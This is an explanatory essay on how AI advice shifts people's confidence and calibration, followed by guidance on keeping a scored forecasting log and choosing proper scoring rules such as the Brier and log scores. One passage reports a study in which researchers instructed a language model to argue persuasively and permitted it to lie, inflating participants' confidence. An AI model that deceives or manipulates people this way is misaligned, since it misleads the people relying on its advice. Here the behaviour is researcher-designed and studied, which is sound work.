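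Without such learning, people tend to take an AI's confidence at face value. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. When it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between people's first and final answers. When it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

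Calibration usually describes a long run of answers, but Fregosi and colleagues apply the term to single answers, calling the AI calibrated in the first case and miscalibrated in the second. Over the whole run, the labels were close to useless, as they pointed the right way on eight puzzles and the wrong way on seven. The gap between 20 points and 2 is also roughly what we would expect if people just followed confident advice and discounted hesitant advice. The experiment therefore shows that people trusted the labels, but it can't show how much a better calibrated AI would improve decisions at work.

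### Following the advice, right or wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether US undergraduates would keep following an AI that was always wrong. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

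The table gives the share of participants who accepted the AI's answer on that fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each conversation? | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
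| One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows come from separate experiments with 123 and 128 people. The last two come from the conversations in a third experiment with 420 people, in which the researchers assigned feedback at random. With feedback, people trusted the bad AI much less, though 61% of them still let it change their minds when they were unsure. Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. People trusted a good AI from the first question rather than gradually coming to trust it, and only evidence of mistakes reduced their trust.

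The first experiment also shows that such conversations can worsen calibration. On the questions that participants were unsure about, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, on a scale where zero meant they had no idea. Converted to a probability of being right, that is a rise from about 60% to 88%. Their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The AI was right on only about half of these questions, so its answers did not justify the added confidence.

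These conversations are a harsher test than ordinary use, since the researchers had told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. But an AI that is wrong every time should also be the easiest kind to catch, because one that is wrong on only one question in ten gives people far less evidence to learn from.

People may also stop noticing what they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes another experiment from 2026 in which the AI advice was wrong. Without AI, participants said they didn't know in 44% of their responses and were correct in 27%. With the AI available, these figures fell to 3% and 9%. Paying people for good answers raised them only to 8% and 16%.

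By contrast, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; version of August 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people followed a good AI too little. Participants judged whether statements were true after seeing a calibrated AI's probability for each one. When such an AI gives a statement a 95% or a 5% chance of being true, anyone who copies it will be right 95% of the time. A person who also knows something about the statement should do at least as well, since they can always copy the AI. But when the AI was confident, people did significantly worse than they would have by copying it.

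Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to the AI's probability and how much to their own reading of the statement. People gave the AI's probability about the right weight but gave too much to their own reading, because they thought their information was better than it was. Earlier researchers had attributed the underuse of AI advice to too little confidence in the AI. If a log shows that someone keeps overruling good advice, showing her how reliable the AI is may therefore not help, since she may be overestimating her own information.

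The AI in this experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

How well people know their own limits also affects how much they gain from advice. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, 2024) showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. Some participants saw an AI's probability for half of the photographs. Participants did not learn the true ages during the task, and the payment scheme rewarded them for reporting their true beliefs. The researchers used the photographs shown without AI to measure each participant's ability (how often their answer was on the correct side of 50%) and calibration (how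 close their average confidence was to the share of answers they got right).

Caplin and colleagues found that among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 20% more from the AI. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most. Suppose two people are each right 60% of the time, but one is 60% confident and the other is 85% confident. The first has good reason to listen to a more accurate AI, while the second will often overrule it. Calibration wasn't assigned at random, so something else about well-calibrated people might explain part of their advantage. Still, someone who becomes overconfident may lose some of the AI's benefit.

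Few of these participants did such work for a living, but professionals can have the same problem. In an earlier experiment that Caplin and colleagues built on, radiologists received predictions from an AI that was more accurate than about three quarters of them. Their performance didn't improve, because they combined the AI's predictions with their own incorrectly.

### Why the results disagree

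Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. AI advice can raise both, so people become more overconfident if their confidence rises more than their accuracy, and less overconfident if it rises less. This explains most of the disagreement about calibration.

| Experiment | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Their own answers, before seeing the AI's | Confidence moved towards the AI's and accuracy stayed the same, so calibration got worse for most |
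| Cau and Spano | Their answers in a task with AI advice | Accuracy rose and calibration improved |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers they worked out with AI | Confidence rose and calibration improved, but people were still very overconfident |
| Jones and colleagues, first experiment | Answers after talking to an AI that was right about half the time | Confidence rose sharply and accuracy didn't |
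| Fernandes and colleagues | Their total score with AI | Accuracy rose, but people overestimated their scores |
| *Designing Against Deskilling* | Their predicted score on a final test | People underestimated their scores, with no significant difference between groups |

A person who adopts both a calibrated AI's answers and its confidence in them becomes calibrated too, at least until she has to work without it, but she becomes overconfident if the AI is overconfident.

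People usually overestimate themselves on hard tests and underestimate themselves on easy ones, with or without AI. An AI that makes a hard task easier could therefore reduce overconfidence even if people get no better at judging what they know. This might explain part of the improvement among the biology novices.

Feedback has the most consistent effect. It reduced the influence of the AI's confidence on people's own, and in the experiments with the always-wrong AI, only feedback made people trust it less. Li and Steyvers gave everyone feedback, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the learning depended on it. Most workplaces don't provide feedback, at least not on the same day.

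Researchers disagree about whether people follow AI advice too much or too little, partly because the answer depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree. Suppose someone gives way in half of her disagreements with an AI. If the AI is right in 90% of those disagreements, she follows it too little. If it is right in only 10%, she follows it too much, even though her habit could be the same in both cases.

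The form of the advice also matters. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations with the AI changed 42% of people's answers to the fifth question, while a message that only stated the supposedly correct answer changed 17%. The fact-checkers and the weather forecasters at Great Falls and Seattle saw only a probability, and the weather forecasters moved about a fifth of the way towards it. People who now discuss their forecasts with a chatbot may well move further towards its advice.

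### What happens over months

Most of these experiments were short. The 50 rounds with the dots took about nine minutes, and the income questions and the photographs each took roughly half an hour. Experiments this short can show that people's confidence moves towards an AI's within an afternoon, but not whether it keeps moving over a year, levels off or returns to where it began.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, January 2026) covers a longer period. It reports three surveys of students and staff at a German university campus over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The share using AI every day rose from 52% to 96%, and the average rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 out of 8. Respondents also solved four mathematical problems, and those who had used ChatGPT for a problem reported whether they thought its solution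 was right. On the hardest problem, the share who believed the solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share of correct answers.

That looks like serious overconfidence, but the sample is very small. The 47.8% accuracy on the hardest problem represents 11 correct answers out of 23, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Only those who had used ChatGPT gave their opinion of its solution, so the two percentages may describe partly different people. Respondents also joined and left between surveys, so a change from one survey to the next could reflect a change in who answered. There was no comparison group without AI. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and call their results exploratory.

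There is better evidence that professionals' unaided performance can decline after they start using AI. A study published in 2025 compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from about 28% to 22%. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI, but the study was not randomised, and changes in the patients or workload could also have contributed.

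The Polish study measured detection, not calibration, because the doctors didn't state how likely they thought it was that they had missed something. The detection rate doesn't show whether their confidence fell to match a drop in detection, which could have left their calibration unchanged, or stayed the same, which would have made it worse.

None of the studies described here tracked the same people's calibration for months while they used AI advice. The biology experiment came closest, with ten novices working through questions over two months, but its calibration curves pool their answers with everyone else's and don't separate early answers from late ones. There is fairly good evidence that AI can shift people's confidence, but almost none on whether the shift accumulates over months or years of ordinary work.

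## What should the log record, and what feedback should it give?

If the factory buyer judged her calibration from memory of last year's orders, she would probably remember herself as a better forecaster than she was. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China or the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao or an agreement on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months later, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten.

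When they believed an event had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they had. The share was 84% after three to six months and 67% after two weeks, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. This bias, called hindsight bias, was weaker for events they believed hadn't happened.

The bias hides the mistakes a forecaster most needs to see. The students reported that 10% of the events they had given no chance had happened. But almost none of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone who gives an event a 30% chance, sees it happen and remembers having said 50%. He resolves to be ready for any event he gives 50% in future, which leaves him unprepared the next time he says 30%.

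Hindsight bias is usually modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) found an average correlation of 0.17 across 122 studies, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) estimated it at 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. But these errors mostly run in the same direction, so they don't cancel out over a year of orders.

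People may also forget some forecasts altogether. Suppose the buyer gives each of 100 orders a 70% chance of arriving late and 60 do, so she is overconfident by ten points. If she forgets half of the 40 that arrived on time, she will recall 60 late orders out of 80, or 75%, and conclude that she is slightly too cautious.

### One entry, field by field

Here is a complete entry for one of her orders.

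| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reason for inclusion | The log covers every order above £10,000 |
| Event | Order 4471, for 2,000 pump housings from a foundry, arrives late |
| Settlement criteria | "Late" means the warehouse system shows fewer than 2,000 undamaged housings at the deadline. The forecast is void if the factory cancels or changes the order |
| Deadline | 30 October 2026, 17:00 |
| First forecast | 60%, at 09:12 on 14 September 2026. The foundry's last two orders were late, but it has since added a shift |
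| AI forecast | 80%, at 09:15 |
| AI version and prompt | Purchasing assistant, version 5.1. "Give the probability that fewer than 2,000 undamaged housings from order 4471 will have arrived by 17:00 on 30 October 2026." Attached: the foundry's last 24 deliveries |
| Final forecast | 70%, at 09:21 |
| Decision | Bought 500 housings from a second supplier |
| Related cases | Orders 4468 and 4475, same foundry |
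| Outcome | Late, with 1,400 housings in the warehouse at the deadline. Settled on 2 November by a warehouse clerk who had not seen the forecasts |

The buyer moved halfway from her number to the AI's, a shift ratio of 0.5. Her squared error fell from 0.16 to 0.09, and the AI's was 0.04. But one order is almost no evidence of which of them forecasts better.

The settlement criteria should be clear enough for a stranger to decide whether the forecast event happened. The word "late" doesn't settle whether an order counts as late if only 1,950 of 2,000 housings arrive on time, or if all 2,000 do but 60 are cracked. If the buyer decides such cases afterwards, she will know which answer makes her forecast look good. Without clear criteria, she could also be forecasting a different event from the one the clerk checks, like the weather forecasters who counted a trace of rain.

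The time stamps show that her first forecast came before the AI's. The version and prompt matter because a supplier can replace the model without changing its displayed name, and a differently worded question may get a different answer. If she discussed the order with a chatbot, the log should keep the whole conversation.

The log should also record every AI the buyer consulted. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a forecasting experiment in which people received advice from both a company's AI and a personal one. Their final forecasts put a weight of 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the company's AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. A log that recorded only the company's AI would miss the personal AI's influence. And if the buyer asks the chatbot on her phone before entering her "first" forecast, that forecast is no longer independent of AI advice.

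The log should include her decision because it can change the outcome. If she had responded to her 70% forecast of a late delivery by paying for air freight, the order might have arrived on time and made a reasonable forecast look wrong. To avoid this, she could forecast something that happens before she can intervene, such as whether the foundry will miss its own casting date. Leaving out every order she rescued isn't a good solution, because those are the orders that worried her most.

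### Which cases enter the log and which get a score

If the buyer chooses which orders to log, her scores could improve because she picked deliveries that are easier to predict. A fixed rule prevents this. She could log every order above a certain value or, if that is too many, let software choose one in five at random.

This problem arose in the forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran between 2011 and 2015. IARPA set the questions, but participants chose which ones to answer. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) therefore compared each person's Brier score with the average for the same question. This corrects for question difficulty, but not for a person's skill in choosing questions they know something about. A buyer working alone can compare her scores only with the AI's.

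AI advice can change which cases people are willing to judge. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI and 1% with it. If the buyer can skip difficult orders, she may start forecasting them once she has an AI. Her calibration could then seem to fall because her log contains harder cases. She should record a first forecast for every eligible order and note separately when she would have preferred not to give one.

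A vaguely worded forecast also can't be scored until someone decides what number the words stand for. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military planners thought the chance of success was about 30%, but their written report called it "a fair chance". President Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good.

A Canadian government unit solved this problem by attaching numbers to its words. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored almost seven years of the unit's real forecasts, made by fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa, in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. Internal versions of the reports gave a number out of ten beside each forecast, so "very unlikely" might be a 1 and "almost certain" a 9. The analysts and their managers could use only nine values: 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10. Policymakers received the reports without the numbers.

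The reports contained 3,881 judgments. Some explained past events and others were conditional, which left 2,315 plain forecasts. Of these, 1,943 had numbers. The rest used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too vague to translate. Two experts from outside the division worked out what had happened. They split the forecasts between them, except for 50 that both judged, and agreed on 90% of those. The outcome was clear for 1,562 forecasts. Mandel and Barnes removed 48 of these for other reasons and analysed the remaining 1,514.

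The analysts did very well. About 94% of their forecasts were on the correct side of 50%, and their Brier score was 0.074. That score is the uncertainty of the events (0.240), minus resolution (0.182), plus a penalty for miscalibration (0.016). The analysts were underconfident, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more to policymakers. Because managers reviewed the forecasts and other experts often contributed, these figures describe the unit's judgment more than any one analyst's. A log meant to detect drift in one person's judgment needs to record that person's own forecast before anyone reviews it.

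Mandel and Barnes left about a third of the plain forecasts out of their main analysis. To see whether this mattered, they gave the ambiguous outcomes partial values such as 0.25 or 0.75, which raised the Brier score to 0.090. Treating the vague forecasts as 50% raised it to 0.097. Both scores are still good, but the second check gives every vague forecast 0.25 whatever happened, as if the analysts had been unsure, so it can't show whether they used "might" when they would otherwise have been confidently wrong.

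In their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts were suitable for scoring. These were again well calibrated but underconfident.

The buyer should keep unscored cases in her log and count them. Suppose she gives 100 orders a 70% chance of being late, the factory cancels 20, and 56 of the other 80 arrive late. She looks perfectly calibrated on those 80, but the late rate for all 100 could have been anywhere from 56% to 76%, depending on how many of the cancelled orders would have been late. If the factory tends to cancel orders from the worst suppliers, the rate was probably towards the top of that range.

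Frequent updates can make a log seem to contain much more evidence than it does. In *The psychology of intelligence analysis*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2015) analysed more than 150,000 tournament forecasts about only 199 events. If the buyer revises one order's forecast every week for ten weeks, she has ten forecasts and one outcome. The last few may also be easy because the lorry is already on the road. Chang and colleagues counted each question once by carrying each forecast forward until the person changed it, then averaging the daily scores. The buyer could simply score the forecast she made when placing the order and keep her later ones to study separately.

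A well-calibrated buyer can look badly calibrated when several of her orders depend on the same event. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a strike will close a port. If it does, all 30 orders coming through the port will be late, and otherwise they will all be on time. The buyer correctly gives each order a 20% chance of being late, but her log will show that either 0% or 100% of them were.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast should always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, forecasters who regard a set of events as interchangeable should expect to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent. The buyer made all 30 forecasts before learning whether there would be a strike, so the log should link these orders in its "related cases" field, and the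 analysis should treat them as one piece of evidence.

### Does asking for a first forecast change the final one?

The first forecast is the part of the log busy people will most want to drop, but it may not take much time. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared radiology readers who saw an AI's findings at the start with others who had to make a provisional decision before seeing them. The provisional decision didn't lengthen the task, but those who made one found the AI's advice less useful.

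Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also reduce accuracy when the AI is good. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which clinicians working on diagnoses scored 75% without AI, 82% when they worked on the case before consulting it, and 85% when they consulted it first. The three-point gap between the AI groups could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who consulted it second (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

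That is a real drawback if the result holds up, but the result comes from only part of the test. The AI alone scored 87%, so anything that moved clinicians closer to its answers would probably have helped them. With a worse AI, the same procedure might have protected them from its mistakes.

The protection would be incomplete. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own assessment and then revised it after seeing an AI's. They moved a little less than halfway towards the AI's assessment, whereas the weather forecasters at Great Falls and Seattle moved about a fifth of the way. The pathologists moved towards the AI whether or not this improved their answer, and they did so more under time pressure.

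Someone who records a forecast before seeing the AI's advice may settle on a different final forecast than if they had seen the advice immediately. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reading mammograms saw their own earlier answers beside the AI's. The study therefore describes their changes as reassessment, not as what they would have done in an independent reading with AI.

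The buyer can measure the effect on her own work. For a random half of her orders, the software would ask for a first forecast, and for the other half it would show the AI's answer immediately. If her final forecasts score about equally well in both halves, asking costs her little accuracy. If they score worse when she commits first, she can ask for a first forecast on fewer orders, still chosen at random. (AI-free trials are different, because in those she never sees the AI's answer.)

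Someone who knows that the AI's answer is coming may enter a careless first forecast. Low-effort forecasts would look like lost skill, even if she could still do well by trying. Feedback on her first forecasts as well as her final ones gives her some reason to take the first ones seriously.

### Which feedback improves calibration

The simplest feedback is to tell the buyer whether each order arrived late. But the buyer can learn little about their calibration from this until many outcomes are known. Even with 20 orders forecast at 70%, the observed rate has a standard error of about ten percentage points. With 200, it falls to about three.

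In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had participants complete 11 sessions. In each session, participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. The researchers then showed them graphs and scores of their calibration and discussed the results for five to ten minutes, but never told them which answers were correct. Calibration improved considerably, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several other tasks and not at all to two.

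The benefit may last for months. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), the researchers retested 15 of the trained people three months to a year later. Their miscalibration penalty was 0.0055, compared with 0.0118 for 12 untrained people. But the researchers warned that the trained group may have done better only because the new test was about as hard as the questions they had practised on.

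They also tested eight experts on probability judgment, including themselves. The untrained people were 5.7 percentage points overconfident, but the experts were 6.8 points underconfident and no better calibrated. The experts knew that people are usually overconfident and had apparently overcorrected. A general warning about overconfidence can therefore do harm, and the buyer needs to know whether she is overconfident or underconfident.

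*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) found that calibration feedback improved calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but didn't improve resolution. Participants forecast football games, 55 in each of four sessions. Giving them their resolution scores didn't improve their forecasts, presumably because they couldn't learn from a low score how to distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

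Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared giving people calibration feedback with teaching them the subject, art history. The feedback reduced overconfidence without improving resolution. The teaching improved resolution but increased overconfidence. If the buyer learns more about her suppliers, including from an AI that explains its forecasts, her confidence could grow faster than her accuracy, so she would need feedback on her calibration as well as information about the suppliers.

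The US tournaments provide the best evidence about forecasts of real events. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over three years. They randomly assigned some participants to an hour of online training before forecasting. The training covered how often similar events had happened before, averaging different opinions, and the risk of both overconfidence and excess caution. Participants also took a practice test with feedback.

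Training reduced overconfidence over the following year from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points among people who forecast alone, and from 2.8 to 0.7 points among those in teams. Most of the change came from lower confidence, and accuracy rose by less than a point. Chang and colleagues found that trained participants' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better in each of four years, although by the third year the training also advised people to choose questions where they had an advantage.

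An intervention that lowers confidence only helps people who are overconfident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course of three to four hours. When the analysts gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained a city's population, they were overconfident before the course and better calibrated after it. When they judged which of two cities was larger, they were underconfident before the course and more underconfident after it. Those who improved most on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mainly made the analysts less confident, and hadn't taught them to judge when they were likely to be right. The study had no comparison group, but practice alone seems unlikely to explain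 why calibration improved on one task and worsened on the other.

Managers can also correct the numbers without retraining anyone. Mandel and Barnes found that the Canadian forecasts became much better calibrated when they changed 75% to 90%, 25% to 10% and so on. The typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies shrank from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. It also turned 90% into 100%, and it is risky to tell a decision-maker that something is certain. A workplace that tries this should keep the original numbers in the log, since corrected ones would hide a change in the person's calibration.

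In 2026, forecasting platforms such as Metaculus keep dated, scored records of forecasts on public questions, but such records still seem uncommon for judgments made at work. Mandel and Barnes wrote in 2014 that intelligence organisations rarely scored their forecasts. In 2024, Kelly and Mandel wrote that the feedback analysts got, if they got any, was neither timely nor thorough, though the studies they cited were from 2004 and 2011.

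None of these experiments compared feedback after a day with feedback after several months, so how soon feedback must come is partly a guess. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants got theirs after each session, and the western weather offices got theirs weekly. In the tournaments, questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and participants saw updated Brier scores as each question closed. Moore and colleagues found that people with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. The delay may partly explain this, but so may the form of the feedback, because people can't tell from a Brier score whether they are too confident or too cautious.

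A quarterly calibration report is a sensible compromise for the buyer, once enough orders have settled to show a pattern. It should cover her first and final forecasts separately. She could also forecast some questions that settle within days, such as whether a supplier will confirm an order by Friday. These would give her quick practice, though Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's results on other tasks suggest that any improvement may not carry over to her six-week forecasts.

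## Which scoring rule should be used, and what does it reward?

The simplest way to score a forecast is to measure its distance from the outcome, but this rewards exaggeration. If the factory buyer gives an order a 70% chance of arriving late, she is off by 0.3 if it does and by 0.7 if it doesn't. If she believes the chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives her an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 100% gives her 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

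More generally, if she believes *p* and reports *r*, her expected error is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − 2p)r

The forecaster's expected score changes linearly with her report, *r*, so the best report is always at one end of the scale. It is 100% when she thinks the event is more likely than not, and 0% when she thinks it is less likely. Her log would fill with zeros and hundreds, and nobody could judge her calibration from it.

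Squaring the error fixes this. Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term depends only on how uncertain she is, so her report doesn't change it. The term before it is zero when *r* equals *p* and positive otherwise. If her belief is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 90% and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can't expect a better score by reporting something other than their belief. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that any other report has a worse expected score. A proper rule therefore encourages honest reporting, but an honest forecaster can still score poorly if her beliefs are inaccurate.

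### Brier score or logarithmic score?

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better under both rules. The expected logarithmic score is −p ln(r) − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which is also smallest when *r* equals *p*, so it is strictly proper too. The two rules differ in how they treat confident mistakes.

| Forecast | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong | Log score if right | Log score if wrong |
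|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Raising a forecast from 90% to 99% increases the penalty for being wrong by about a fifth under the Brier score and doubles it under the logarithmic score. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives the example of someone who is certain that a football match between Brazil and Ghana will be a draw and receives an infinite penalty when Brazil win. The Canadian intelligence analysts could enter 0 or 10 out of ten, so a single mistake at either end would have given their whole unit an infinitely bad average under the logarithmic score.

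Suppose the buyer has given 100 orders a 70% chance of arriving late, and 70 were late. Her average Brier score is 0.21 and her average log score is 0.61. She then gives another order a 99.9% chance of being late, and it arrives on time. Her Brier average gets about 4% worse and her log average about 10% worse. If she had said 100%, her Brier average would be almost the same, but her log average would become infinite and stay infinite however many later forecasts were correct.

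The rules also differ in how heavily they penalize errors in small probabilities. If an order has a 3% chance of being late and the buyer says 1%, the mistake adds 0.0004 to her expected Brier score, the same as saying 50% when the chance is 52%. It adds 0.013 to her expected log score, about 16 times what the mistake near 50% adds to that score. Over a thousand such orders, she would expect 10 late deliveries and get about 30.

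For a log that will run for years, the Brier score is the better main measure because one typing error can't dominate the average and the score can be split into parts for studying calibration. The log score is also worth calculating, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends for any evaluation of probability forecasts, partly because it translates directly into probabilities. An average log score of 0.61 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the buyer gave to what happened was about 54%. Her software should refuse forecasts of 0% and 100%, with limits such as 0.5% and 99.5% fixed in advance.

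### Which decisions does the score reflect?

Suppose a late delivery would cost the factory £10,000, and the buyer can prevent the loss by spending £1,000 on spare parts. She should buy them if the chance of a late delivery is above 10%. She would buy them whether her forecast was 60% or 90%, but moving from 5% to 15% would change her decision. If she buys the parts and the order is on time, she has wasted £1,000. If she doesn't buy them and the order is late, she is £9,000 worse off than if she had.

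Every proper rule for yes-or-no events amounts to a weighted sum of regrets like these over many possible thresholds. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) sets out the weights. For a threshold *t*, the regret, as a share of the possible loss, is *t* for acting needlessly and 1 − *t* for failing to act when action was needed. The Brier score is twice the average regret when all thresholds from 0 to 1 count equally. The logarithmic score weights each threshold by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50% and about 101 at a threshold of 1%, so it heavily penalises confusing 1% with 3%.

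Two proper rules can rank the same people differently. Suppose half of a factory's orders have a 3% chance of being late and the other half have a 50% chance. A buyer forecasts 1% and 50%, while her colleague forecasts 3% and 45%. Compared with forecasting the true chances, the buyer's expected Brier score is worse by 0.0002 and her colleague's by 0.00125, so the buyer ranks higher. Her expected log score is worse by 0.0066 and her colleague's by only 0.0025, so the colleague ranks higher under that rule.

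Which forecaster is better depends on the cost of protection. If protecting an order costs 2% of the possible loss, the buyer's forecasts are worse, because she leaves the 3% orders unprotected. If it costs 48%, her colleague's are worse, because he leaves the 50% orders unprotected. They would make the same decisions at any cost outside the ranges 1% to 3% and 45% to 50%.

Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting each forecaster's average regret against the threshold. They call the plot a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy of the Great Falls experiment, who used similar diagrams in the 1970s. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper rule. If the curves cross, which forecaster scores better can depend on the rule.

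In one example, professional economists and a statistical model based on interest rates estimated the probability of a US recession over 186 quarters. The economists had lower regret at every threshold, but the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain only at low thresholds. Someone who would act only on a high probability of recession therefore had less reason to prefer the economists.

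The buyer should keep a strictly proper score for the log and use a Murphy diagram to check whether a difference in scores matters for her decisions. Brown (2002) notes in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* that a better score on some measure doesn't necessarily make forecasts more valuable to the people who use them. Scoring her only at her own threshold of 10% would be proper but not strictly proper. Forecasts of 11% and 99% would always get the same score, so she would have no reason to distinguish between them. The workplace should announce the rule before outcomes are known, so that nobody can choose the one that makes their results look best.

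### How bad incentives return

Under a proper scoring rule, people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. But people often want something else, such as first place. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance and one who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her estimate of her chance of winning to 80%.

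Contestants do choose forecasts to improve their chance of placing well. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. He said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated 10,000 tournaments of ten yes-or-no questions. The forecasters who reached the top five most often were skilled ones who changed their answer closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Highly skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached it least often, behind even unskilled ones who got lucky. Exaggerating helps less when there are more questions. The 1970s ranking of western weather offices was a contest of this kind, but it covered thousands of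 forecasts each season, so it probably did little harm.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly best if it picks the winner without using chance. Their solution is a lottery in which each of *n* contestants has a chance of

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the squared error. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% gives herself a 50.5% chance of the prize if she says so and 49.4% if she says 95%. Honesty pays, but only just, and nobody's chance can exceed 2/n. A second version holds a lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. With enough questions, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins, but the questions must be independent, unlike orders that all pass through one port. Neither lottery can use the logarithmic score, because an unbounded score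 could produce impossible chances.

It is simpler for a small workplace not to give prizes for rank. Sempere and Lawsen suggest rewarding a group in proportion to its joint score, which also gives colleagues a reason to share what they know.

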